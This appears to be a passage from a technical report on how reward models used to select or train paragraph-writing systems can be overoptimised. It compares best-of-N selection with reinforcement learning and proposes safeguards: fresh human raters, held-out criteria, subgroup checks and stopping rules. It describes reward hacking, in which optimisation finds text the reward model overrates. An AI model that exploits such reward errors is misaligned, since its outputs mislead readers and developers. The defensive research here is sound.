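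Choosing among ten candidates also limits how common a flaw can become. A flaw that occurs in one candidate in 1,000 can appear in at most about one selected paragraph in 100, however much the reward model overrates it. Training has no such limit, because each update changes what the writing model produces, and text that was once rare can become common. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved the writing model much further from its starting point than selection did. At the same reward-model score, though, the two methods gave fairly similar true scores, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Training therefore does not necessarily end worse, but it can go much further before anyone notices a problem. The direct evidence on perception ratings comes from Study 3, which tested selection among ten candidates but did not train a writing model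 on the reward.

### Conditions for safer use

Every test of the system needs new readers whose ratings did not help train the reward model. They can reveal when a paragraph scored well only because the reward model misjudged it. But new readers probably have the same biases as the earlier ones, so developers also need criteria that do not depend on readers' impressions. For instance, developers could check whether the paragraph keeps the writer's claims, and whether readers can still tell writers who did well in a quiz on the topic from those who did badly. Developers should not use these criteria for training or selection, because a system that optimises for them can learn to satisfy them without becoming more faithful.

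The reward should set limits rather than be maximised. A system with a tolerance band can pick at random among the candidates inside it, which avoids searching for the one with the most favourable error. A developer can also have the system choose high-scoring candidates more often, but not always. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, this kind of selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

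Developers usually penalise a model during training for moving far from its original version. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early, and Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail if errors in the reward have heavy tails. The penalty therefore cannot replace testing with people.

An average can hide harm to a small group, so developers should check the results separately for groups such as people who write in a second language or in dialect. These checks need more data. The earlier design, with 400 pairs and two readers per text, has a standard error of 0.9 points overall. If 5% of the writers use a dialect, the estimate for them uses only 20 pairs and has a standard error of 4.2 points, which is too large to reliably detect a 5-point distortion. The developer would need to recruit several hundred dialect writers to match the overall precision.

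Developers should decide in advance when to stop adding candidates. They could have the reward model pick the best of three candidate paragraphs, then of ten, then of thirty, and have new readers rate the selected paragraphs each time. They cannot use the reward model's score to decide, because it tends to rise whether or not the text improves. With 400 separate pairs at each step and two readers per text, a change in average distortion has to exceed about 2.6 points to be distinguishable from chance. If going from ten to thirty candidates reduces the predicted distortion by 4 points but readers see no improvement, the developer should go back to ten. A final panel of new readers should then rate paragraphs selected at the chosen setting, because picking the best of several noisy test results exaggerates the gain, just as picking the best of ten paragraphs does.
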